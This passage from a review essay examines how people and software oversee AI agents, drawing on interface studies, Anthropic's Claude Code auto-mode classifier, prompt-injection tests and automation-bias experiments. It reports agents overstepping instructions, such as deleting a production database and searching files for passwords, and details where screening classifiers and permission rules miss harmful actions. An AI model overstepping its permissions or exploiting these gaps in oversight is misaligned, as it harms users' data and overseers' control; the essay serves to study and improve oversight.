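Training is on the list, so the dispute with advocates of simulated practice is about what should come first and whether practice would be enough. Mitchell and colleagues note that breaks, rotation, separate roles and audits still work when a supervisor's judgement is poor. Training depends on that judgement, and a well-trained manager with 300 prompts to clear before lunch will probably skim them. This is a good reason to fix the workload first, but it applies more to fatigue than to ignorance. A well-rested reviewer who did not know how biologists average data would still have accepted the fruit-fly result.

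Most of the remedies come from research on other kinds of automation, and a few are new proposals. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what redesign can achieve in ordinary work. It is a field study that followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. The assistant was a chatbot, but reading records of what an AI system has done is also a large part of supervising agents.

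The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that it made any difference. After two months, the researchers added five features to the interface, including a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing them with other tutors. They also changed the assistant once in response to the tutors' comments. Tutors liked the filter and the sharing page, but they still could not tell whether their comments mattered. Their feedback was contradictory because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave.

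Faas and colleagues conclude that someone in charge has to set that standard because an interface cannot supply it. Their evidence is limited, since the tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface and nobody counted the errors they caught. But the conclusion is sensible, and it applies to training too, because nobody can score a learner's decisions without agreeing on which ones are right.

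### Procedures instead of suspicion

The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser wants to change what training teaches. In *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools*, he recalls that security departments told staff to be suspicious of links and attachments they needed for their work. He argues that telling staff to "be careful with AI" repeats the mistake, because people can't stay suspicious of a tool that helps them all day.

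Zeltser would teach employees to contact the security team, rather than debate the tool, when an AI tool recommends something outside normal limits or suggests getting around a process. Zeltser also proposes confirmation steps that an agent can't bypass, logs that record both the AI's suggestions and the employee's actions, and exercises that measure whether people report strange behaviour.

A rule like this is easy to teach and practise. It would suit an invoice agent that changes a supplier's bank details, or a coding agent that searches for passwords, as the one at PocketOS did. It would help less with a plausible analysis that breaks no visible rule. Zeltser reports no trial results, so the case for such a rule rests mainly on the poor record of general warnings.

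### What better interfaces have achieved

If poor design is the main problem, a better display should help people catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent used a web browser, and an interface called Magentic-UI listed its steps and showed screenshots.

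In the first study, participants worked with the agent on several tasks, including calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this calculation gave the wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though they took longer with the list. The study used different tasks for each format, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

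For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface, with links to the supporting evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four finished runs with the new interface and four with a version of the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Old interface | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
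| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 | none |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size is Hedges' *g*, a difference measured in standard deviations. The counts follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published, and they look worse for the new design than the percentages do. The catch rate was 54% with both interfaces. The whole gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old interface. The intervals are wide, so a larger study might find a real benefit or none.

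Misplaced confidence may have risen because the researchers prepared the list from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. Basing the ticks on independent checks might have produced a better result.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 22 people 16 tasks on mock websites. Each task contained one dark pattern, a deceptive interface design such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data. The participants did eight tasks themselves and supervised recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web agent, doing the other eight. They could pause a recording, or skip ahead to show that they disagreed with the agent.

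Supervised runs avoided the trick more often than people working alone on 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often on four and less often on two. (The study's text reports 14 improvements, but its results table shows 10.) The avoidance rate rose from 33% to 80% for harmful default settings but fell from 40% to 25% for unnecessary account registration. About 11 people did each version of a task, so one person could change a rate by about nine points.

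The supervisors don't deserve all the credit, because in an earlier test without supervision, Operator avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. A supervisor could help most with those five, and supervised runs avoided them between 25% and 82% of the time.

Supervising also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no manipulation 66% of the time when they watched the agent and 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and 13 said they had to guess why it made its choices. Tang and colleagues recommend showing the agent's reasons on the web page instead of in a separate panel, and having the agent hand over control when several options are reasonable.

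Knowledge seems to matter regardless of the display. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, errors that the supplied tests did not reveal. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, while experience with agents made no measurable difference. The proportion fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, with the same interface, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed. There was no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the tasks, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that design explains most failures.

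Mitchell and colleagues can answer the disappointing interface results, because they already regard better tools as necessary but insufficient. People rarely study explanations closely, and may trust an agent more just because it offers one. No display can prevent fatigue in a long session or give a reviewer the right expertise. That is a fair reply, but their case then rests mainly on breaks, rotation and separate roles, which none of these studies tested.

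They could also point to how quickly the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* relaxed. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, but if alertness fades anything like that fast, supervisors can't rely only on a course they finished last month.

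## The case for handing routine checks to software

If alertness fades within a few tasks, a company can try to stop depending on it. Advocates of automated screening want software, instead of people, to check each action. People would decide in advance what the agent may do and handle the cases the software can't settle.

The argument starts with how people treat approval prompts. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of requests if that many were harmless. Stronger evidence is that about 62% of users have either switched off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off.

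Many people also admit to reading requests quickly. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 48% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about prompts said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. One interviewee complained of having to click something every 10 seconds.

Asking for approval more often can even make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as limited. Each request uses up some of it and makes a careless approval of the next request more likely, so the safest system asks about fewer actions than it could. This result comes from a model of fatigue, not an experiment with people.

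In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between constant permission prompts and an AI reviewer they could barely inspect or control. The case for automating routine checks therefore depends on how well the AI reviewer works.

### How auto mode works

Auto mode, the screening system in Claude Code, is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes, in order, how auto mode handles an action.

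A user or administrator can set fixed rules that allow, forbid or require a prompt for particular commands, and ordinary software applies these rules first, without using a model. Auto mode suspends any permission broad enough to let the agent run any code. Next, it lets through most actions that only read information and most edits to files in the project folder, which developers can usually inspect and undo. Most other actions, including shell commands and network requests, go to a classifier, a second language model that approves or blocks each one.

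When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the tool results so that hostile text on a web page could not reach it. The agent still reads such text, so a separate scanner checks incoming material for prompt injection and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

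A developer can lift some blocks by asking for the exact action. A request for a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history, lifts the block on it, but "clean up the repo" is too vague. Sending code or passwords to an outside service is under a hard denial, which no request in the conversation can lift, so the developer has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

The default rules cover much of what went wrong at PocketOS. One blocks the agent from deleting stored data that it did not create and the user did not name. As an example of what the classifier should stop, Anthropic also describes an agent that hits a login error and starts searching files for other credentials.

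A rule only helps if the classifier applies it correctly. The version Anthropic described in March 2026 worked in two stages. A fast first stage, instructed to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5% of the actions in a sample of ordinary work by Anthropic's employees. A slower second stage reconsidered only those actions and cut the false block rate to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true two-stage miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

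In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), the classifier took this as permission for a force push.

### People and software on the same commands

The strongest evidence for auto mode is an experiment in Anthropic's August announcement. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

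Testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often one side caught what the other missed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

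Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the catch rate only from 89% to 89.6%. They stopped 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that the software missed were usually harder for people to catch too. A person clicking through prompts is therefore unlikely to catch many of the software's mistakes.

The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed flat. Fatigue probably explains much of the decline. However, each tester met only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have included more of the people who click fastest.

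### How far the result reaches

The testers were not working on their own projects, so a deleted database would not have harmed them. Some may have assumed that a study environment was safe, or that their job was only to finish the coding task. Developers might take more care with their own company's data, although the survey answers and the number of people who switch prompts off suggest that many don't. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the product that won.

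The announcement gives no false block rate for either side of the experiment. Other figures suggest that auto mode doesn't block indiscriminately. The March version wrongly stopped 0.4% of ordinary actions, and Gusto, an Anthropic customer, sees at least one block in about 10% of sessions. If 5 in every 1,000 actions were harmful, a classifier that caught 89% of them and wrongly blocked 0.4% of the rest would stop about four harmful actions and four harmless ones. About half its blocks would be justified, compared with 7% for the supervisor in the earlier example, which used the same base rate. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different versions of the classifier and different sets of actions.

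The experiment's largest gap on the question of training is that it had no group of testers who were taught what dangerous commands look like and given practice before being compared with the rest. The 13.6% therefore measures how untrained people behave in a long queue of prompts. Training would need an enormous effect to match the software on this task, but the experiment doesn't show how much it could improve people's performance.

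People can do much better under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided whether to allow each action blocked 59.6% of these oversteps.

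Several differences could explain why the participants did much better than Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in plain language, the participants spent only about two and a half minutes on the decisions, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. The two catch rates aren't directly comparable, because buying a lounge pass is more a matter of taste than wiping a disk. Still, the result suggests that 13.6% is not a fixed human limit.

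Yan also tested a mixed arrangement in which a model approved eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven unauthorised actions, of which participants approved 46%. Good screening did little for safety here because people still made the final decision with the same habits. Auto mode avoids this problem by blocking the action and having the agent look for another route, at least until the blocks accumulate.

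### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm: overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

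Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they are hard to interpret. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of them with serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, perhaps because they reacted to attempts that auto mode had blocked, the shares would be 6% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they worked on riskier systems. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but would be weak evidence on its own.

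### Tests by outsiders

Auto mode did much worse in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested an early version on instructions that left the scope or risk of the task unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of those that went too far. More than a third of the actions were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it still missed 70% of those that went too far and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

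Ji and colleagues chose these instructions to be difficult, so their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's lower figures for ordinary work. It does show how much the software depends on the person who writes the request. If a developer hasn't made clear which files the agent may delete, the classifier has no good way to tell.

Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tested prompt injection, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode's screening helps, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with no screening at all. The same test offers better evidence for screening in general, because attacks on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 6% with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer.

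Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, agreed that automatic screening is better than constant approval but asked for more independent confirmation. He also pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Later that month, he noted that outside researchers had since reported attacks that Anthropic's tests did not cover.

Software, like a person, can misjudge a familiar command that runs a harmful program. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes a checker that runs each command first and bases its decision on the observed effects. In the paper's test material, every dangerous task has a safe twin with the same request and command, so a reviewer who looks only at the wording can't tell them apart.

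### Plans, permissions and exceptions

Even Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The classifier also does less than a supervisor. It checks whether an action is dangerous or unauthorised, but it cannot assess whether the work is correct. The fruit-fly analysis, for instance, broke no security rule.

People seem to engage more with plans than with single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval but only 3% of permission requests. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, when the user is already thinking about the task. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't show that people notice dangerous steps. An exercise could test whether they do by mixing sound plans with plans that contain one harmful step, then scoring both how many harmful plans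 people catch and how many sound ones they reject.

Setting permissions is a separate skill, and mistakes are easy to miss. By default, the classifier trusts the project folder and the code repositories already connected to it, so someone has to list the company's other trusted destinations in plain English. Anthropic's instructions show several possible mistakes. An administrator who writes a new list of blocked actions but forgets the marker that keeps the defaults removes the built-in blocks on force pushes and production deployments. A rule that requires a prompt before "git push", the command that uploads code, doesn't match the same command with an extra option in the middle. Telling the agent "don't push" works only while that message stays in the conversation, and the software may drop it when condensing a long conversation.

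Giving people a page of settings doesn't teach them to use it. Yan's third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of unauthorised actions, a smaller share than participants who had no rules. Yan added some people to this group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison a little.

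Deciding which exceptions to allow also takes judgement. Suppose auto mode stops an agent from uploading a report to a company's cloud storage. The developer can approve that one upload, add the storage folder to the trusted list, or add the whole cloud account. Adding the whole account ends the interruptions fastest, but it grants far too much access, as PocketOS's access token did. When auto mode goes back to asking for approval after repeated blocks, the supervisor may not have looked at a command for hours and may have lost some of the skill needed to judge one.

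Training would have to change too. In a browser game about approving or denying requests, learners practise the decision that software is taking over. A more useful exercise might have them write the permissions for an agent, run 200 simulated actions under them, and then review which harmful actions got through and which harmless ones were blocked. Learners who chose "ask" for everything would have to answer a prompt for every action. In another exercise, learners could review ten blocked actions, half of them false alarms, and find the narrowest change that lets the legitimate work continue.

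Some practice with single commands would still be worthwhile, because administrators can turn auto mode off, and organisations that use Anthropic's settings for U.S. health-privacy law start in manual mode by default. For everyone else, practice is best limited to the few commands that change a production system, where a supervisor has time to spend several minutes on each.

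## Does meeting failures in practice help people catch them?

The case for simulated practice depends on the disputed claim that someone who has met a failure in an exercise will catch the next one. Practice should help if people miss failures mainly because they don't know what to look for. But if they have stopped paying attention, a course may change little, and a company would do better to redesign the job or buy screening software. The most direct evidence comes from psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology, who gave engineering students an automated assistant and then made it fail.

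### A spacecraft that mostly runs itself

The students worked with AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems keep the cabin air's oxygen, pressure, temperature and other properties within safe limits. Occasionally a part such as a valve or sensor breaks, and an automated aid raises an alarm, identifies the fault and lists the steps for dealing with it. In the basic version, the student sends a repair order and controls the damaged subsystem by hand for the 60 seconds the repair takes.

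Students can check the aid's diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings. Each reading appears only when the student clicks on it and disappears after 10 seconds, so the researchers know what each student looked at. On the side, students also write down one reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears. Like a manager whose agent is issuing refunds, they can't give the automation their full attention.

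The aid can fail to raise an alarm when something breaks, which leads to omission errors, or give a wrong diagnosis, which leads to commission errors. In the earlier invoice exercise, the disabled duplicate warning resembles a missing alarm, and the agent's false summary resembles a wrong diagnosis.

### Practice with missed alarms

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports on 24 students who had never used AutoCAMS. The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find faults by hand. On another day they practised with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The researchers told all of them that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it.

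The aid worked perfectly throughout this practice for half of the students and missed two of the ten faults for the other half. Students wrote down every fault they noticed. After each 20-minute unit, the experimenter told them how well they had done, to make sure they knew about the missed alarms.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last. The researchers excluded one student who had not followed the instructions.

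| Failure in the test | Students who were only warned | Students who had practised with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm | 80% did not notice the fault | 18% did not notice |
| Second missed alarm | 22% did not notice | 18% did not notice |
| Wrong diagnosis | About 74% of all students followed it | No difference between the groups |

The first row is strong evidence against relying on warnings. Every student had heard that the aid could fail, but 8 of the 10 who had only heard it missed the first failure, compared with 2 of the 11 who had also met failures in practice. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the groups were so small that the practised students' true miss rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

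In the two minutes before a fault, the practised students also opened more readings, about 19 a minute compared with 14 for the others. They had apparently learned to keep checking while the alarm was silent, which is how people can catch a fault the alarm misses.

By the second missed alarm, the gap between the groups had almost disappeared. The practised students did no better than before, so the others had more likely learned from the first missed alarm, three faults earlier, than simply faced a fault that was easier to notice. They seem to have learned about as much from one failure during the test as the practised group had from two in training.

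That makes practice look powerful but also a little redundant, since people can learn the same lesson at work. The argument for practice then depends on how much damage the first failure does. At PocketOS, an agent deleted a production database, whereas a failure in a simulator does no damage.

### Practice with wrong diagnoses

Practice with missed alarms did not help students catch the wrong diagnosis. The students who caught it had opened 89% of the relevant readings when checking diagnoses during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed the aid. How closely students watched the system between alarms made no measurable difference to whether they caught the error.

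In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, the laboratory planted wrong diagnoses in the training instead. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who received only a warning, but they didn't look at the system any more often when there was no alarm. Together, the two experiments suggest that people learn to check the particular function they have seen fail.

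Bahner and colleagues consider this behaviour sensible, because a fault in one function doesn't necessarily make the others unreliable. They recommend that training include a failure of every automated function. That is feasible for an aid with two main functions, but an agent that reads invoices, edits supplier records, sends emails and reports on its own work has many more, and a new version may add others. A supervisor who has practised only with prompt injection may go on trusting the agent's summaries.

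Wrong advice may also do more damage than missing advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, let people get used to a reliable aid in a similar simulation, then either removed its advice or made it wrong. Both failures made people slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. This suggests that a confident false report from an agent is a bigger threat to its supervisor's accuracy than no report, so a course that simulates only missing warnings would leave out the more harmful failure.

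The largest of the Berlin experiments tested whether meeting one wrong diagnosis helps people catch another. It is the second of two in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). Its 88 students first had to pass a 45-minute test of finding faults by hand. The researchers then warned them all to cross-check the aid. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. In this experiment, the aid also carried out the repair once the student had confirmed its diagnosis.

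| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, with no earlier failure | Followed it, after one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (about 30 minutes) | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 (about 2 hours) | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Manzey and colleagues conclude that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure. The totals only narrowly support this conclusion. If one more of the students who had met an earlier failure had followed the wrong diagnosis, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

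Nearly all of the difference also came from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the two groups differed by one person. The lesson may have begun to wear off, or this may be chance, because each cell had very few people.

Records of students' checking suggest that the lesson lasted. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey), an earlier report of the same experiment, found that one early failure sharply reduced students' trust in the aid, and that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for it. Their checking didn't decline as their trust recovered. Over the two hours, they opened 97% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for students who had met no failure. But two hours is a short time, and a supervisor might work with an agent for months between serious failures.

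The rate at which people followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from about 20% to about 75% across the Berlin experiments, although the task was nearly the same. None of these rates is a good guide to how often supervisors will accept an AI agent's false report. The comparisons within each experiment are more useful, and they suggest that meeting failures in practice helps people catch them.

### Looking without seeing

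Some students followed a wrong diagnosis after opening all the evidence against it. In the first of two experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 42 students used one of three versions of the aid, and another 14 worked without it. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to identify.

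Of the 18 students who followed the aid, 11 had opened every reading they needed. Students who caught the aid's error spent longer on the readings when these contradicted the aid, while those who missed the error kept to their usual pace.

In the 88-student experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation immediately after each student's final decision and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who had followed the wrong diagnosis, 6 had not opened all the necessary readings. The other 5 had, but 4 of them could not report correctly what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower. The fifth student remembered all the contradictory evidence but could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid anyway. Among the 77 students who caught the error, only 4 had trouble recalling the readings.

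Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people check a reading without taking in the result. The wrong diagnosis would also have led the students to expect a normal nitrogen flow, so they may instead have read the number correctly and later misremembered it to match the aid's diagnosis. The questionnaire can't distinguish between these explanations, but in both cases the student did the check without benefiting from it.

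This creates a problem for any exercise that scores supervisors on whether they opened the right record. In the invoice exercise, a learner could open the supplier's contract, glance at the account number and still approve a payment to a different account. A better exercise would ask the learner to enter the account number from the contract before deciding. Mitchell and colleagues, who want to redesign the job first, recommend similar pauses in real work, which have the advantage of remaining after the course ends.

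### Whether training can prevent automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic in their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that automation bias, the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own checking, "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. They were nearly as pessimistic about complacency, which they said people can't overcome with "simple practice".

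Critics of training could reasonably quote this statement, but Manzey also co-wrote the experiments in which practice reduced errors. The statement is consistent with those results if "prevented" means "eliminated". Two of the 11 students who had practised still missed each silent fault, and two of the 44 people who had already met a wrong diagnosis followed another. A company therefore has some evidence that a course would reduce errors, but the course would not remove automation bias.

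"Simple practice" also seems different from practice with planted failures, because someone who spends more hours with a reliable aid mostly learns that it is reliable. Manzey and colleagues later cited the review when they suggested that designers of training consider giving operators experience of failures.

Practice may not be enough for supervisors who are already overloaded. The review traces both complacency and automation bias largely to attention, and it finds complacency when other tasks compete with monitoring. Practice can redirect attention, as it did when students learned to look at the readings while the alarm was silent. But those students opened about a third more readings per minute than the others, and overloaded supervisors may not be able to keep that up. This supports reducing supervisors' workload before training them, so that they have time to use what they learn.

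The missed-alarm experiment and the 88-student one also don't report a false block rate, which is how often students rejected a correct diagnosis. The practised students' extra checking suggests that they didn't simply reject more.

### Training people to work with AI agents

Several recent experiments have trained people to work with AI agents, but they mostly measured how well people used the agent.

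*Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams* (Wu, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes two pilot studies built around an open-ended design challenge. Players could add or remove stations by hand or get help from an AI partner. Some received early guidance in how to use the AI (scaffolded practice), while others learned at their own pace. Guided players worked with the AI much more consistently and kept using it regularly in the test sessions, but they did no better at the task.

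A later study, *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), made the same comparison in a logistics game that was new to the players. Guided players again worked with the agent more, and this time they also tended to get higher scores. The agent's help mattered most when the stakes in the game were highest. Knowing when to call on an agent is a useful skill, but a supervisor also has to be able to tell whether the agent's help is good.

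Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, gave 60 people different introductions to an agent before they played a surveillance game with it. Each player flew one aircraft and the agent flew another, and together they had to identify targets and weapons without losing too much health. Twenty players read a six-page description of how the agent worked, 20 played a training round with it, and 20 learned only how to give it commands. All 60 then played four rounds of four minutes.

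| Measure | Basic instructions | Six-page description | Training round with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per round | 1,275 | 1,287 | 1,295 |
| Correct answers about the agent's behaviour (out of 3) | 1.50 | 1.85 | 1.84 |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and the groups were about equally aware of what was happening in the game. But both the description and the training round made players more likely to send the agent to identify weapons, which was sensible because its aircraft could take more damage. Players who had practised with the agent also used its automatic mode more, especially in the first two rounds. Several players in the other groups avoided that mode because they didn't understand it and didn't want to experiment during a real round.

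Practice has the benefit of letting people experiment freely, but more use of automatic mode could mean either well-founded trust or complacency. The results from Bowers and colleagues can't show which, because the study did not test whether players could catch the agent's mistakes. More control did not always help either, since seven players gave the agent so many detailed commands that they neglected their own aircraft, and some of them failed the round.

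Using an agent more can increase harm. If a team delegates 500 tasks a month, 1% of them go wrong, and the supervisor catches 60% of those, an average of two bad results get through each month. If a course persuades the team to delegate 800 tasks but leaves the catch rate unchanged, that average rises to 3.2. Anyone who measured only how much the team uses the agent would still consider the course a success.

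*Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026) addresses the related question of whether people can efficiently learn teamwork skills for working with agents. Teamwork and supervision both require some understanding of what the agent will do next, but a supervisor sometimes has to stop the work instead of helping it go smoothly, as a good teammate would.

For agents built on language models, the closest evidence is *Looks Fine to Me*, in which participants improved between rounds, but the study had no comparison group. No published trial appears to have given people practice with planted failures by such an agent and then compared their catch rate with that of people who were only warned.

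### What ordinary work teaches

Supervisors will learn something from working with their agents even without a course, so simulated practice has to teach them more than ordinary experience does. Anthropic's usage records for Claude Code give some idea of how that experience may change supervision. Experienced users approved fewer actions by hand than new users but interrupted the agent more often.

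The Berlin researchers' account of trust would predict something like this. Each correct result makes people a little more willing to rely on the system, while a failure reduces that willingness by much more. A developer who has seen hundreds of good edits and a few bad ones might well stop approving each action but still step in when the work resembles an earlier failure.

The usage figures can't confirm that explanation. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks that need more correction, and people who had bad experiences may have stopped using it. An interruption to rename a variable also counts the same as one that prevents the loss of a database.

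If people learn mainly about failures they have met, ordinary work will prepare them for some failures better than others. In the survey of 203 developers described earlier, about twice as many had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task as because it was about to run a risky command. Developers will therefore probably become quite good at noticing misunderstandings but remain less prepared for destructive commands. They will learn least from silent errors, because those go undiscovered.

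In the Berlin experiment, after every 20 minutes of training, the experimenter told students how many faults they had detected. Few supervisors get similar feedback at work. The feedback may be a large part of why the practice worked, because missing a planted failure and never hearing about it would probably reinforce a learner's habit of trusting the agent.

### An experiment that could settle the question

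A trial with AI agents would need to separate the effect of meeting a failure in practice from the effect of being told about it. The Berlin experiments don't fully do this, because their comparison groups were told only that the aid might fail, not that the alarm could stay silent while the oxygen ran low, and they saw no example. A detailed description might have helped these groups almost as much as practice helped the others.

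Researchers could recruit people who already supervise agents and give them all the same general warning. One group would spend an hour supervising a simulated agent that made no mistakes. Another would spend the hour supervising one with planted failures, and would get a review after each failure. A third would study written accounts of the same failures, including the evidence that revealed them.

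Afterward, everyone would supervise an agent through a long run of mostly harmless actions while doing other work. The harmful actions would include missing warnings, false reports and dangerous commands, and each learner would have practised with only some of these. Researchers would record the share of each kind of failure that people caught and the share of harmless actions they blocked. They would also ask people what they had seen just before each decision, as Manzey and colleagues did, to find out whether those who missed a failure had not looked at the evidence or had looked at it without taking it in.

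The trial would have to be much larger than the Berlin experiments. Suppose that people without practice caught about 14% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and that practice doubled that rate. If each person met one dangerous command, researchers would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

If people who had practised caught no more failures than those who had read the written accounts, companies could save the cost of building simulations and hand out a few pages of good examples instead. If practice helped people catch only the kinds of failures they had practised with, trainers would have to decide which failures mattered most and update the exercises whenever the agent changed. If their false block rate rose as fast as their catch rate, the course would mainly have taught them to block more often.

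## Does practice carry over to new failures and real work?

The AutoCAMS students took their test on the same simulated spacecraft they had practised on, and practice helped mainly with the kind of failure they had already encountered. Supervisors will face other kinds of failure in real work. Transfer is how much practice improves performance in a different or real situation.

Near transfer is improvement on tasks much like the practised ones. Suppose a learner has caught an invoice agent changing a supplier's bank account because of hidden text in a PDF. Catching the same change in another invoice a week later would be near transfer. Far transfer is improvement on tasks that share only a principle with the practised ones. The same learner would show far transfer by noticing that a coding agent is about to upload a password file because of an instruction it read on a web page.

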